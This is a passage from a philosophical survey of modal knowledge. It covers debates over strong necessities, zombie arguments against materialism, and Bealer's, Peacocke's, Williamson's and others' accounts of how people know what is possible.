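Sydney Shoemaker's view that the laws of nature are necessary looks like a second source of strong necessities. He holds that a property such as mass has its role in the laws essentially. A property that made things resist acceleration or attract each other in a different way would not be mass, so there is no possible world where mass obeys a different law of gravity. Yet physicists had to discover the law by observation, and they can coherently conceive of a different one.

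Chalmers doubts that properties are tied this strictly to their roles. He argues that even if they were, and the law of gravity were therefore necessary, it would not be a strong necessity. Someone who imagines gravity with a different constant may be imagining a possible world where mass is replaced by "schmass", a different property with a slightly different role. If we consider that world as actual, the alternative law is true, just as it is true that water is not H₂O if we consider the XYZ world as actual.

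A strong necessity requires that schmass worlds be impossible too, and that every possible world have only the fundamental properties and laws of ours. Chalmers sees no good reason to believe this, and Shoemaker's argument does not provide one. The argument concerns what would count as mass, and nothing follows from that about whether something else could have existed in mass's place.

Kallestrup (2006), in *Physicalism, conceivability and strong necessities*, tried to find strong necessities in physics using the rationalist's own assumptions about meaning. Suppose that a quantum-mechanical description picks out H₂O, and that both expressions pick out the same substance whichever way we consider a world. The identity would then be a strong necessity, because reasoning alone would not reveal it. Kallestrup concluded that some of Chalmers's complaints about strong necessities are unwarranted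 and that the rest apply equally to dualists. Chalmers answers that someone who conceives of this identity being false is imagining a situation in which different quantum laws give matter with that quantum structure different chemical properties. This situation is possible unless our laws hold in every world, so Kallestrup's case, too, needs that extreme view of laws.

### Consciousness and zombies

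The third candidate has attracted the most argument. A zombie, in this debate, is a being physically identical to a conscious person that has no experiences at all. Let P be the complete physical truth about our world, and let Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone is conscious. Chalmers argues against materialism, the view that everything is physical, in these steps:

1. It is conceivable that P and not Q.
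2. If this is conceivable, it is primarily possible.
3. If it is primarily possible, then either it could have been the case or Russellian monism is true.
4. If it could have been the case, materialism is false.
5. So either materialism is false or Russellian monism is true.

Russellian monism is the view that physics describes only what matter does, while consciousness depends on what matter is like in itself. If it is true, a person who imagines zombies keeps the structure of our physics but changes what matter is like in itself. Chalmers thinks the view is arguably a form of materialism, though one that many materialists would reject.

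The first premise can be very modest. We need only imagine that a person's physical duplicate has a different experience for a moment, perhaps seeing a slightly different shade at one point in the background, rather than that the duplicate is a complete zombie.

Type-A materialists reject premise 1. Some of them hold that being conscious just means having states that play the right role in thought and behaviour, and that a zombie is therefore a contradiction in terms. Type-B materialists accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. On their view, scientists could discover that pain is the firing of nerve fibres called C-fibres, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. The identity would be necessary because all identities are, but we could still conceive of it being false because we would have had to discover it.

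A person who conceives of water that is not H₂O has found a real possibility in which something merely looks like water. But the conceivability of zombies cannot be explained away like this, because whatever feels like pain is pain. So if type-B materialism is true, "if P, then Q" must be a strong necessity.

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin explain why zombies are conceivable by saying that we think about brains and experiences with separate mental faculties, so the two would seem separable even if they were one thing. Chalmers objects that we also think about colour and shape with different processes, and nobody infers that red squares are impossible. We need an explanation of why conceivability should mislead us in this case, and the psychology of conceiving does not give us one.

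Brian Loar offers a more ambitious explanation. A hiker can recognise a kind of cactus on sight, and think of it as "that sort of cactus", without knowing that it is the species she has read about. Loar suggests that we recognise our own pains in a similarly direct way, so one property can fall under two unconnected concepts. But the hiker recognises the cactus by its appearance, which another species might have shared, and this is why she can fail to know that her two concepts pick out the same species. Loar agrees that we do not recognise pain by some further, accidental appearance. Chalmers replies that the pain case therefore lacks the feature that explains the cactus case.

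Goff and Papineau, in *What's Wrong with Strong Necessities?*, offer a simpler explanation. They call a term radically opaque if it reveals nothing substantive about the thing it refers to. Perhaps "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for one Roman, are like this. If so, we can think that Cicero is not Tully without describing any possible situation, not even a closely related one. If "pain" and "C-fibre firing" are also radically opaque, the same is true of the thought that there is pain without C-fibre firing. They add that this could hold even if every other example failed, since the way we refer to experiences might be special.

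Chalmers replies that in some possible worlds the names "Cicero" and "Tully" trace back to different men, and that if we learned our world was one of them, we would say that Cicero was not Tully. In the case of pain, he replies that our concepts of experience are not opaque, so anyone who has the concept of a particular experience can know a priori which experience it is. Philip Goff agrees about experience. He defends strong necessities in general, but he thinks that the one proposed for pain does not exist and that physicalism is false.

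Joseph Levine argues that a strong necessity need not be a brute one. If pain is C-fibre firing, we can explain why it is necessarily C-fibre firing, because identities are necessary. Chalmers responds that the identity itself then needs explaining. Chemistry can explain why the liquid in the lakes is H₂O, but nobody can explain why C-fibre firing should be pain, as Levine himself pointed out. Whether identities need explaining is disputed, and we can have evidence for an identity that we cannot explain. On Levine's proposal, though, a perfect reasoner who was told that pain is C-fibre firing could infer that it is necessarily so. Without being told, she would know only that the two always occur together, and she would have to judge whether it was simpler to count them as one thing.

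Materialists can also use the S5 argument. It seems conceivable that materialism is true, so by the rationalist's principle it is possible that P necessitates Q, and in S5 it follows that P does necessitate Q. But if zombies are conceivable, the same principle implies that P does not necessitate Q. Chalmers answers, as he did in the god case, that we can conceive of materialism only in the sense that we see no contradiction in it. Many people find it very hard to imagine how an experience could be a physical process, but he does not think this difficulty is secure enough to be a premise for either side.

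Philosophers who know these arguments well still disagree. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, about 37 per cent answered that zombies are conceivable but not possible, about 24 per cent that they are metaphysically possible, and about 16 per cent that they are inconceivable. Not everyone in the first group necessarily believes in strong necessities. The question did not define "conceivable", and some of them may have meant that zombies seem conceivable until one thinks hard enough. Still, we would not expect the answers to be so spread out if ordinary philosophical skill were enough to settle the matter.

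### One space of worlds or two

Since the cases leave the dispute open, rationalists need a general reason to expect conceivability and possibility to coincide. Chalmers's argument from economy is supposed to supply it. In full, it has four premises:

1. To make sense of thought and language, we need a space of worlds that includes every coherent scenario.
2. Nothing prevents us from having one, because we can construct such worlds out of sentences.
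3. Together with the two ways of considering a world, this space accounts for all the uncontroversial facts about possibility and necessity.
4. We have no separate concept of metaphysical possibility for a second, narrower space to answer to.

Chalmers concludes that there is only one space of worlds, a view he calls modal monism, and that there are therefore no strong necessities. Those who believe in strong necessities must posit a second space of worlds, which makes them modal dualists.

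The first two premises are fairly safe. Even a type-B materialist can follow a story about zombies, and needs zombie scenarios to say what the story is about. David Papineau attacks the third premise in his half of the joint paper with Goff. He assumes, with Kripke, that a person could not have had different parents, and points out that a person could have been born somewhere else. So it is necessary that Owen Papineau is his father, but not that Como is his birthplace. Conceivability does not explain the difference, since it is equally conceivable that either fact is false. Adding the facts does not help, since once either fact is given, it is equally contradictory to deny it. Papineau suggests that possibility has to do with causes instead, and that the possibilities are the ways history could have gone differently.

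Chalmers answers that the difference comes from our concept of a person. He imagines a language with the word "schmerson", which works like "person" except that schmersons have their birthplaces necessarily. Its speakers would be describing the same worlds with a different concept, so they would not be wrong about anything. But he concedes that we cannot define what might have been the case in terms of what is conceivable. His monism is therefore the claim that both notions apply to the same worlds, not that possibility reduces to conceivability. Papineau's example does not refute that claim, because nothing in it rules out a world where someone just like him has another father. Papineau would need his causal account of possibility to exclude coherent worlds altogether, and he only sketches that account.

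Even if one space of worlds is enough to explain everything that needs explaining, a second kind of possibility may not have to be useful in order to exist. Neptune existed before astronomers needed it to explain the orbit of Uranus. Similarly, whether there could have been a world without a god does not seem to depend on whether a theory of language needs such facts. Considerations of economy can leave us with no reason to believe in a second kind of possibility without giving us evidence that there isn't one.

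This is why the fourth premise matters. Chalmers thinks that dualists, unlike the astronomers who wondered about an eighth planet, don't know what they are asking. We ordinarily talk about what may be the case for all we know and about what could happen given the laws of nature, and he finds it very hard to produce everyday examples of any kind of possibility between the two. If there is no such concept, there is no further question to answer with the second space. But theologians who ask whether God had to exist seem to understand their question, and they don't think they are asking what is coherent or what the laws of nature allow, so Chalmers has to say that they are confused about what they mean.

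A further difficulty is that Chalmers's answer to the god case requires modal rationalism to be a priori. Elsewhere he insists that only conclusive justification counts for this purpose, which he says comes from proof and analysis and not from inference to the best explanation. But the claim that one space of worlds explains the data more economically than two is an inference to the best explanation. It may make modal rationalism reasonable to believe without showing that its falsity is ideally inconceivable. Only the fourth premise, a piece of conceptual analysis, could show that.

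Dualists also have to explain why conceivability should be any guide to possibility if the two are independent. Chalmers asks why there should not be "just one metaphysically possible world, or 37". Richard Chappell's answer is that a coherent situation is possible unless something explains why it is not. This would let a dualist keep conceivability as a guide, but it would also rule out strong necessities. *Strong Possibilities* (2007), crediting the question to a fellow blogger, Wo, asks on what grounds a dualist can deny that some incoherent situations are possible if some coherent ones are impossible.

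### Knowing what one is conceiving of

Goff's half of the joint paper describes a dualism that avoids these problems. A conception is transparent if the thinker knows what she is conceiving of. Someone who conceives of a sphere as a sphere knows that having that shape means having every point on the surface the same distance from the centre. Conceiving of it as "David's favourite shape" doesn't give her that knowledge. Goff proposes that a situation is possible if and only if it remains conceivable under a transparent conception. There are still two spaces, because some situations are conceivable only to people who do not fully grasp what they are thinking about. But the narrower space is part of the wider one by definition, and no mysterious extra modality is needed to distinguish it.

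On this view, we can conceive of water that is not H₂O because the concept of water does not reveal what water is. A chemist who thinks of water as H₂O finds this idea contradictory. "Cicero is Tully" may be a strong necessity, which is consistent with the view because anyone who can conceive of its being false does not fully grasp who Cicero and Tully are. A necessary god is harder to reconcile with the view, because if we fully grasp what it is to be omniscient, a world with no omniscient being is transparently conceivable and therefore possible.

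Papineau suspects that the notion of transparency has been adjusted to give the right answers. A transparent conception of Papineau must apparently include his parents but not his birthplace, and it is hard to see why unless we already know which is necessary. Goff has since conceded that there may be nothing to grasp about what makes an individual that individual. For individuals, he now asks only that we add the truth about who is identical to whom. "Lewis Carroll exists and Charles Dodgson does not" seems coherent, but it becomes contradictory when we add that Carroll was Dodgson. "Lewis Carroll exists and Karl Marx does not" stays coherent when we add that they were different men. This handles identities but doesn't answer Papineau's question about parents, unless being the child of those parents is part of what it is to be him.

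Goff's rationalism requires more of a reasoner than Chalmers's does. She must be skilled at detecting contradictions and also have concepts that reveal the natures of things. She may need chemistry to get such a concept of water, and no amount of reflection on an opaque concept will make it transparent.

### Whether the idea of a strong necessity is coherent

Cleeveley (2022), in *The a Priori Truth of Modal Rationalism*, argues for modal rationalism without relying on parsimony. He claims that if it were ideally conceivable that there are strong necessities, we could have no modal knowledge of the world. Since he holds that we do have some, he concludes that strong necessities are not ideally conceivable and that modal rationalism is an a priori truth. The first step has some force. If strong necessities are ideally conceivable, then however carefully we imagine a situation, we cannot rule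 out by reasoning that one of them makes it impossible.

The knowledge in question must be of possibilities that never came about, since anyone who knows that something happened can infer that it was possible. A critic can reply that we often know things without being able to rule out every coherent alternative. Most of us think we know that we have hands, although we can coherently suppose that we are dreaming. Someone who agrees with Yablo that conceiving is like seeing will say that modal knowledge is no different. Sceptics about modality will reject the second step instead.

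Cleeveley has since gone further and argued that the notion of a strong necessity is incoherent. Metaphysical necessity is supposed to be absolute, with no exceptions. If it depended on some feature of reality that only observation could reveal, that feature could coherently have been different, and an omnipotent god could have made it different. Only logic together with the meanings of our words would limit such a god, and reasoning can discover those limits. So if metaphysical necessity is absolute, no strong necessity is metaphysically necessary.

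The argument depends on the word "absolute", which Mallozzi, in *What Is Absolute Modality?*, considers ambiguous. Arguably, coherence is not absolute either, because it is only what logic allows given the facts about meaning, much as physical possibility is what logic allows given the facts about physics. Cleeveley rejects the comparison, arguing that without meanings we have not yet described anything that could be possible or impossible. A more direct reply is to deny that metaphysical necessity has to be absolute. Clarke-Doane, in *Modal Objectivity*, takes seriously the idea that it is not the strictest real kind of necessity. The standard examples would then be necessary in one sense and not in another, and there would be no further question about whether they were necessary without qualification.

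Roca Royes (2025) defends a similarly relaxed attitude to the dispute over whether a Kantian or an Aristotelian modality deserves to be called metaphysical. Roca Royes favours the Aristotelian one but thinks the dispute is a distraction, because the two are not rivals and there may be benefits in accepting both. If that is right, Chalmers's demand that a second modality be shown to be useful is reasonable and might be met. A perfect reasoner who coherently imagined a godless world would then know that it was possible in one sense, but might not know whether it was possible in the other.

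## Intuition and understanding as sources of modal knowledge

Both sides in the dispute over strong necessities assume that a good reasoner can tell which situations are coherent. It is easy to tell that a married bachelor is incoherent, because a bachelor is by definition unmarried. It is much less clear how anyone can tell that nothing can be red and green all over at once, since a person can define "red" without mentioning green.

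Many rationalists answer that we just see it. Mallozzi and colleagues describe Laurence BonJour's view that understanding the claim about red and green is enough for a person to grasp directly, without inference, that it must be true. Philosophers call this rational insight or rational intuition. Most of its defenders accept that it can be wrong, so it gives some justification that later reasoning or evidence may defeat.

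In *On Knowing What Is Necessary*, Wright (2002) describes what makes the colour case hard. People learn to apply "red" to things that look one way and "green" to things that look another. Once they know the two looks, they recognise without further teaching that a red surface cannot also be green, yet it is very hard to set out this recognition as premises and a conclusion. Wright thinks such cases are common. Mathematicians seem to have reached the axioms of arithmetic in the same way, by reflecting on concepts that people had long used for simple tasks.

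### Intuitions as evidence

George Bealer developed one of the most detailed accounts of insight. In *Intuition and the Autonomy of Philosophy*, he describes an intuition as a conscious episode in which something seems true to the intellect. For example, a student may read that "not both P and Q" is equivalent to "not P or not Q" and at first have no impression either way, but after a moment's thought the equivalence seems true to them.

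Such a seeming is different from a belief. Bealer believes many theorems because he has seen the proofs, although they do not seem to him either true or false. It still seems to him that every condition determines a set, although he knows that it leads to paradox. He compares this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which one line still looks longer than the other to someone who has measured both and found them equal.

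Rational intuitions also present their contents as necessary. Most people expect a house to fall if someone digs away the ground beneath it, but they can see that it might have stayed up. By contrast, it does not seem possible for a surface to be red and green all over.

Bealer uses the colour case, which for him concerns colours as they appear to us, to show that some intuitions do not come from definitions. His reply to an empiricist who would trust only the intuitions that do is that nobody can tell the two kinds apart by how they feel. It seems equally obvious that a part of a part of a region is part of that region and that a descendant of a descendant of an organism is a descendant of that organism, but traditionally only the claim about descent counts as true by definition. Because drawing this distinction takes a good deal of theory, he recommends provisionally accepting all intuitions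 as evidence.

In *The Origins of Modal Error*, Bealer (2004) objects to treating conceivability as the basic guide to possibility. A person gets evidence when something happens to her, such as a sensation or a seeming. But a situation is conceivable if someone could conceive of it, which is a modal fact, not an event. He thinks that if actually conceiving of the situation gives her evidence, it does so because the situation then seems possible to her. Chalmers could accept this, since his thesis is about what follows from ideal conceivability. He would still need to explain how a reasoner knows that her conception is coherent, and intuition is an obvious candidate explanation.

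### Why understanding might lead to truth

Intuitions would be poor evidence if they had no connection with the truth. Bealer (1999), in *A Theory of the A Priori*, argues that even a reliable connection is not enough. He imagines a creature that guesses the answers to very hard mathematical questions. Its guesses are always right, because much cleverer beings have proved the answers and send them by telepathy. Since the creature doesn't know this, its guesses give it no reason to believe the answers. Bealer concludes that intuition must have a necessary connection with the truth, at least for people who are thinking in good enough conditions, and he tries to explain this connection by what it is to understand a concept.

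His main example is a woman who begins to use the word "multigon" in her diary. She applies it to pentagons, octagons and other figures with many sides, but has never considered triangles. Suppose the word already expresses a definite concept, which she fully understands, and which covers either all closed figures with straight sides or only those with at least five. When she asks herself whether a triangle could be a multigon, the answer should seem to her to be yes if the concept is the broader one and no if it is the narrower one. If she got the answer wrong while thinking clearly, we would say that she had not fully understood the concept.

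Bealer turns this into a general definition. Let *l* be a level of intelligence, attention and memory, and let *c* be a stock of concepts. A person settles a statement *p* stably if two conditions hold:

1. At some *l* and *c*, the best theory that she builds from her intuitions implies *p*.
2. At every level *l′* ≥ *l*, and with every stock of concepts *c′* that includes *c*, the best theory that she builds from her intuitions still implies *p*, as long as she understands *p* in the same way.

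Full understanding is then the way of understanding for which

*p* is true ⟺ she could settle *p* stably.

Here "she" includes anyone with the same evidence and understanding. The formula rules out stable mistakes when read from right to left, and truths that she could never settle when read from left to right. The left-to-right half is too strong for "water is H₂O", which nobody could settle without chemistry. For claims like this, Bealer requires only that she could settle that the claim has a true counterpart in some possible community whose evidence is just like ours. He thinks most of the central concepts of logic, mathematics and philosophy do not need this exception, because their content does not depend on what our surroundings are made of.

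On this account, someone who fully understands "red" and "green" does not have to derive their incompatibility from definitions. Since nothing is both, she could conclude that nothing is, and becoming more intelligent would not change her mind. A much more intelligent agent with the same full understanding would agree with her once it had thought the matter through.

But more intelligence would not make up for a lack of understanding. In another of Bealer's examples, a woman introduces the word "chromic" for certain colours before she has seen grey. Until she sees it, she cannot consider whether that shade is chromic, however clever she is. In a variant, the laws of nature prevent her from seeing grey, and any attempt to give her the experience would kill her. Bealer still credits her with full understanding, because someone in her position could have seen grey in a world with different laws.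 The "could" in his definition is therefore very weak. It fits the claim that a truth is knowable in principle, but it doesn't imply that any actual agent will come to know it.

### Does insight explain anything?

Bealer defines full understanding as the kind that leads to true intuitions. Critics such as Paul Boghossian object that this doesn't explain why understanding leads to true intuitions. Similarly, saying that opium has a "dormitive virtue", which just means a power to put people to sleep, doesn't explain why opium puts people to sleep.

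Bealer replies that a necessary connection needs a different sort of explanation from a contingent one. One can properly explain why a certain kind of understanding must go with true intuitions by saying what that kind of understanding is. He points out that philosophers also define belief partly by its relation to desire, and desire partly by its relation to belief, without making either notion trivial.

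This defence seems fair, but it makes it harder to know whether anyone meets the definition. We cannot first check that a person fully understands "red" and then conclude that her intuitions about red are right, because having the right intuitions is part of full understanding. Bealer says it would be arbitrary to deny that some possible thinker could fully understand most of the central concepts of philosophy. *Bealer and the autonomy of philosophy*, a reply published in *Synthese*, argues that even if he is right about what it takes to possess a concept, it would not follow that critical reflection on our intuitions could answer philosophy's central questions.

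Another objection is that intuitions may reflect our habits of thought rather than the facts. Wright raises Wittgenstein's suggestion that people who seem to discover a new axiom are partly adopting a new rule. Perhaps we refuse to call any surface both red and green because of how we have chosen to use the words, and then mistake our refusal for a discovery about surfaces.

Bealer has several answers to doubts of this kind. People who speak no English have the same sort of intuitions, so the intuitions are not about English words. Intuitions are also hard to dislodge, whereas an authority can make a person doubt almost any belief. But people who speak different languages may share habits of thought, and the Müller-Lyer illusion also persists, even in people who know that the lines are equal.

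*A Theory of the A Priori* also gives a more ambitious answer, that nobody can consistently reject intuitions altogether. Bealer considers a follower of Quine who believes that only experience is evidence, that a theory is justified only if it belongs to the simplest overall explanation of the evidence, and that natural science is that explanation. None of these three principles is part of natural science, so by her own standard she is not justified in believing them. Bealer recommends that she also count intuitions as evidence. This is a good argument against anyone who holds all three principles, but it does not show which intuitions to trust. She could accept intuitions about what counts as good evidence and still suspect that the intuition about red and green only reflects how human vision works.

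Bealer admits that intuitions about possibility are sometimes wrong. Many people initially think that there could be a barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves, until they are asked whether he shaves himself. Either answer leads to a contradiction. Bealer compares some of these errors to a cold that a healthy patient will get over without treatment. A person's understanding of a concept may lapse briefly, but Bealer thinks her other intuitions are sound enough for her to find the mistake by further reflection.

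### Peacocke's principles of possibility

Christopher Peacocke tries to explain modal knowledge without appealing to intuition. Merely possible situations have no effects on us, so we cannot detect them as we detect tables. He suggests that understanding "possible" and "necessary" consists in tacitly knowing a set of principles, and that the same principles determine what is possible. Mallozzi and colleagues note that he models this on grammar, where native speakers can recognise a badly formed sentence by relying on rules they could not state.

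The principles are about assignments. An assignment gives each concept in a statement an extension, which is the set of things the concept applies to. (For a name, it gives the thing named.) As Wright explains, the principles determine which assignments are admissible:

- An admissible assignment must work out each extension by the rule that fixes the concept's actual extension.
- It must respect what is essential to things. If people could not have had different parents, no admissible assignment gives anyone different parents.
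- Any assignment that satisfies these requirements is admissible.

A statement is possible if it is true under at least one admissible assignment, and necessary if it is true under all of them. For example, the rule for "bachelor" is that its extension B equals M ∩ U, where M is the extension of "man" and U is the extension of "unmarried". So every bachelor is unmarried, no matter which men and which unmarried people there are. A 500-floor skyscraper is possible because the principles allow an assignment under which one exists.

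If R and G are the extensions of red and green, we need R ∩ G to be empty under every admissible assignment. But each colour's rule mentions only its own look. Since Peacocke admits every assignment that nothing excludes, he has to say what excludes assignments that put a surface in both R and G. He could add a principle that no surface can have both looks at once, but then we would want to know how people know it. If they know it by reflecting on the two looks, the account relies on insight again. Wright concludes that Peacocke's account does not make the colour case any clearer.

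Wright also asks how the principles would help a thinker who knew them explicitly and had unlimited reasoning power. Such a thinker would have trouble even working out what is possible for bachelors, because she would have to know that the rule for "bachelor" is essential to the concept. Wright adapts an example from Quine in which all creatures with hearts in fact have kidneys. If the thinker treated "has kidneys" as the rule for "has a heart", she would wrongly conclude that a creature with a heart and no kidneys is impossible. To avoid such mistakes, she must already know which rules hold necessarily, and she can't learn this from the principles without arguing in a circle.

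She must also know that necessity is truth under every admissible assignment, and Wright argues that the account again takes this for granted. Rusu extends these criticisms to other accounts based on principles and doubts that anyone could justify, without circular reasoning, the claim that such principles are necessary.

On Peacocke's view, a much more intelligent agent with our modal concepts would apply the same principles faster and to harder cases, but it would not have acquired the principles by being more intelligent. An agent that lacked the principles would have no concept of possibility, and so no false beliefs about it. Bealer similarly has to say that an agent who permanently disagrees about red and green does not fully understand the question. Both philosophers can explain why capable agents with the same concepts would agree, but they give no reason to think that intelligence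 alone would lead an agent to have those concepts.

### Adelstein's argument from explanation

Matthew Adelstein, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, defends modal rationalism without relying on a theory of concepts. In *A Limited PSR As Applied to Modality*, he starts from the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that everything has an explanation, and applies it to modal facts:

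1. Every modal fact has a sufficient explanation.
2. Reasoning alone could in principle reveal any such explanation.
3. If reasoning alone could reveal a modal fact's explanation, the fact is knowable a priori.
4. So every modal fact is knowable a priori.

To support the claim that every modal fact has an explanation, Adelstein imagines someone who thinks there had to be many universes. Her evidence is that a single universe would probably not have been suitable for life, so if one had been possible, we would probably not exist. When he asks why a single universe is impossible, she says there is no reason. This is hard to accept, and Adelstein finds it just as hard to accept that zombies are impossible for no reason. Someone who believes in unexplained necessities can still keep her view, since it is strange but not contradictory.

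Explanations have to stop somewhere, and Adelstein says they can stop at facts we understand just by grasping what they are about. He thinks nobody needs a further explanation of why pain is bad, because anyone who knows what pain is like can see that it is. The colour case fits well, since someone who knows how red and green look does not seem to need a deeper reason why a surface cannot look both red and green all over.

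But Adelstein also says that a modal fact has a satisfactory explanation only if one could work it out a priori. This comes close to assuming that reasoning could reveal every explanation, which defenders of strong necessities deny. To explain a fact is to say why it holds, and it may hold for a reason that nobody could discover by reflection. Levine's materialist, for example, can say that zombies are impossible because pain is C-fibre firing. A reader commented on Adelstein's post that many who reject his view do not think the impossibility of zombies is inexplicable. Adelstein could reply, as Chalmers does, that the identity itself needs explaining, but his argument would then depend on that older dispute.

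Witmer (2018), in *Metaphysics and A Priori Vindication*, offers some help with this premise. He thinks situations are possible by default. If something outside a situation prevents it, that obstacle might have been absent, so a situation is strictly impossible only if something about its own nature prevents it. Every impossibility is therefore explained by truths about the essences of the things involved. When we add these truths to a description of the situation, we get an obvious contradiction.

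Reasoning must also be able to reach those truths. Witmer conjectures that for every truth about a thing's nature, some concept of the thing would let a thinker know that truth a priori, though perhaps only a godlike being could grasp the concept. A materialist can accept this and say that a godlike concept of pain would reveal that pain is C-fibre firing, and that zombies seem coherent to us only because our own concept does not reveal this.

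To rule that out, Witmer must also claim that a thinker with enough information about her situation could work out by reflection which of her concepts pick out the same thing. He supports this claim by considering the theory that baldness has an exact but unknowable cut-off. He thinks the theory sounds much less crazy if its defender adds that we can know a priori what sort of facts fix the cut-off. In his view, we are bothered by the idea that ideal reflection might not reveal what our own thoughts are about. The materialist can reply that this is true of our thoughts about pain. Witmer says that defenders of his view still have to explain why we should trust a thinker's reflective judgements about what her concepts pick out.

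### Gerken on human beings and gold

Rationalists also rely on conditionals like Kripke's, of the form "if *p*, then necessarily *p*". Gerken (2015), in *Philosophical Insight and Modal Cognition*, uses the term "ambitious modal rationalism" for the claim that all true conditionals of this kind are a priori, which he thinks is probably false.

One example is the conditional that if Socrates is human, he is necessarily human. In Kafka's story, Gregor Samsa wakes up to find that he has turned into vermin, and Gerken asks how we know that this could not have happened to Socrates. Reasoning alone does not rule out that being human was just a stage of his life, as being married to Xanthippe was. Gerken suggests that we can rule this out because we have learned some biology, such as that species change only over many generations. Perhaps the conditional seems obvious only because the biology is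 so familiar.

Gerken's other example is gold, which is necessarily a metal but only contingently precious. To know this, a person needs some idea of what a metal is. He looked up what a metal is and was still not certain, and he doubts that thinking harder about the word "metal" would have helped.

A rationalist can reply by moving the extra information into the "if" part of the conditional. She would then claim to know a priori that if Socrates is human, and if human beings develop and reproduce in certain ways, then he is necessarily human. Gerken accepts that a strategy like this might save a more modest rationalism. It should satisfy a rationalist who already lets observation supply the non-modal facts, provided that the added information is non-modal. Facts about DNA and reproduction are non-modal, but the claim that no human being could survive becoming vermin is not. If the "if" part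 has to include that claim, reasoning has not supplied the modal knowledge.

Gerken's examples do not cast doubt on the colour case, at least if red and green are ways of looking, because we need no laboratory result to know how they look. He also does not dispute the principle that true identities are necessary, or conclude that modal knowledge is just ordinary empirical knowledge. A chimpanzee might have the concepts of a chimpanzee, an animal and perhaps even necessity, and still be unable to justify the belief that chimpanzees are necessarily animals. Gerken suggests that it would lack abilities that do not themselves depend on evidence from experience, such as sophisticated reasoning or a real understanding of modal concepts. An agent that had superb abilities of this kind but knew no biology might still be unable to tell whether Socrates could have woken up as vermin.

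## Empiricist, sceptical and rule-based accounts of modal knowledge

If an agent needs biology to tell whether Socrates could have woken up as vermin, it may also need experience to answer many other questions about what is possible. Rationalists think experience supplies facts, and we then work out by reasoning what is possible given those facts. Some of their rivals think we know what is possible in much the same way as we know how rocks and tables behave. Others think we know much less about possibility than philosophers suppose, or that there is less to know. These rivals also disagree about what an agent would gain from being more intelligent.

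### What would have happened

Timothy Williamson starts from our everyday ability to judge counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened if things had been different. In his example, you are in the mountains and see a rock slide into a bush. You wonder where it would have ended up without the bush, so you imagine it bouncing down the bare slope into the lake. You now know that the rock would have ended up in the lake if the bush had not been there.

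Mallozzi and colleagues explain how Williamson gets from counterfactuals to modal facts. Let A □→ B mean "if A were the case, B would be the case", and let ⊥ stand for a contradiction. Then:

□A ↔ (¬A □→ ⊥)

◇A ↔ ¬(A □→ ⊥)

So A is necessary just when a contradiction would follow if A were false, and A is possible just when no contradiction would follow if A were true.

Strohminger and Yli-Vakkuri point out in *Moderate Modal Skepticism* that the second equivalence follows from two plausible principles. The first is that if q must be true whenever p is, then q would be true if p were: □(p → q) → (p □→ q). The second is that if p is possible, so is anything that would be true if p were: (p □→ q) → (◇p → ◇q). Suppose that A is possible. Then A would not lead to a contradiction, because by the second principle that contradiction would be possible, and no contradiction is. Now suppose that A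 is impossible. Then "if A, then ⊥" holds in every world, because A is false in all of them, so by the first principle a contradiction would follow if A were true. Replacing A with ¬A gives the equivalence for necessity.

For example, a reasoner might ask whether gold had to have atomic number 79. She supposes that gold has atomic number 78 and fills in the story. She knows some chemistry, so she keeps the fact that gold is the element with 79 protons in each atom. The gold in her story then both has and lacks 79 protons, which is a contradiction, so she concludes that gold necessarily has atomic number 79. When she supposes instead that the rock ended up in the lake, she finds no contradiction however realistically she imagines it, so she concludes that this was possible.

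Williamson calls the result "armchair" knowledge. It does not rest on any particular observation, but experience has not only taught the reasoner her concepts but also trained the imagination she relies on. He thinks the distinction between a priori and a posteriori knowledge is too superficial to be of much use here.

Some philosophers reject the equivalences because they think many counterfactuals about impossible situations are false. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the equivalences seem to make all such counterfactuals true, including "if gold had had atomic number 78, the Moon would have been made of it".

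### Which facts to hold fixed

A more widespread objection concerns which facts you may keep when you imagine a scenario. When you imagine the slope without the bush, you drop the fact that the bush stopped the rock. But if you keep the fact that *something* stopped it, you have to imagine another obstacle, and the rock never reaches the lake. Williamson appeals to our general sense of how nature works to decide which facts to keep, and that does seem to be enough for rocks.

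It is less obviously enough for gold. Gold has atomic number 79 and is precious. A reasoner who holds the first fact fixed gets a contradiction when she supposes that gold has atomic number 78. But if she holds the second fixed, she also gets a contradiction when she supposes that gold is worthless, and she will conclude that gold is necessarily precious. She needs a reason to hold only the first fixed. The obvious one is that gold could have been worthless but could not have had a different atomic number, which is what she was trying to find out. Paul Boghossian, Tuomas Tahko and Sònia Roca-Royes have raised versions of this worry.

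One reply is that the reasoner need not know which facts are necessary, as long as she reliably holds the right ones fixed when she imagines a counterfactual situation. Williamson can also say that he never meant to explain modal knowledge from scratch, only to show that it is a special case of a skill we already have. But neither reply explains why anyone would reliably hold the right facts about gold fixed. Someone who is bad at imagining where rocks will go will sooner or later be corrected by seeing where they do go, but it is hard to see what would correct someone who always held fixed that gold is precious.

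Antonella Mallozzi has suggested a way of choosing. She takes the essence of a kind of thing to be the property that explains many of its other properties. Scientists can usually discover this property. The atomic number of silver, for example, explains why all samples of silver share a density, conduct heat and electricity well and combine with other chemicals as they do. Gold's preciousness explains nothing comparable, so the reasoner may drop it. This is an improvement, but it relies on the principle that whatever is essential in this sense is also necessary. A property could explain a great deal about how gold in fact behaves without its being obvious that gold has it in every possible world.

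A more intelligent agent could follow a supposition much further than we can and would overlook fewer contradictions. That may be nearly all it needs in mathematics, since a proof by contradiction already has the form Williamson describes. One supposes that the theorem is false and works out what would follow. In the case of gold, though, two agents who kept different facts fixed could both reason without a mistake and still disagree about what is necessary, however long they thought.

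Christopher Hill proposed a related account in 2006, on which a statement is necessary if it would still be true whatever else were the case:

□P ↔ for every Q, (Q □→ P)

Hill would test whether 2 × 3 = 6 is necessary by asking whether it would still be true if only abstract objects existed, or if things dissolved into new things as soon as anyone counted them. If it would still be true in a good range of cases, we have reason to think it is necessary. He adds that evidence tends to confirm the counterfactuals we accept, which suggests that we are good at judging them.

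Casullo (2012), in *Conceivability and Modal Knowledge*, objects that the test works only for someone who already knows whether the statement is true. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A person who does not know whether it is true cannot say whether it would still be true if everything were in flux. Once she knows that a statement of the relevant kind is true, she can infer from a general principle that it is necessary, as in Kripke's inference about Hesperus, without considering any cases. On Casullo's reading, then, the skill of judging counterfactuals contributes nothing to modal knowledge in Hill's account.

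### What has happened to similar things

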